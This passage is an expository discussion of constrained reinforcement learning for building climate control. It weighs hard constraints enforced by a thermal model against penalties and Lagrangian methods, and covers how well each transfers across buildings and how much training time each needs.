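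A hard constraint on an outcome also needs a model that can translate the outcome into a set of permitted actions. The heat balance does this for a room's next temperature, but Chen and colleagues warn that projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when outcomes are random or far in the future. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example from civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking whether it is permitted may take extensive simulation. The usual fallback is to penalise invalid actions, which the paper criticises for mixing a definite fact about what is allowed with a noisy reward. Another option is to learn the limit from data. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, this reduced violations on most tasks with limits on the state but did not eliminate them. If the model is accurate and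 one step of foresight is enough, planning with it directly is also worth trying, since both planners beat every learned policy in the building study.

A hard constraint handles changes in the reward or the shadow price better than a penalty does. The penalty weight tuned on six buildings failed in some others, while the hard constraint needed no weight. But the constraint carried over only because the software re-estimated each zone's thermal behaviour as it ran. With a fixed model, the filter would have enforced the old buildings' limits in the new ones. A designer who expects the system to change and cannot update the model may do better with a penalty on measured violations, provided that training continues after deployment.

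Finally, the choice depends on where training will take place. At one step every five minutes, 50,000 steps take almost six months in a single building. Over that time, the penalised learners still had about 150 times the comfort loss of the projected learner. The Lagrangian learner's clear lead came at 3 million steps, or more than 28 years of operation. Training for that long is practical only in a good simulator, and in a real building the tenants would have to live with the early violations.
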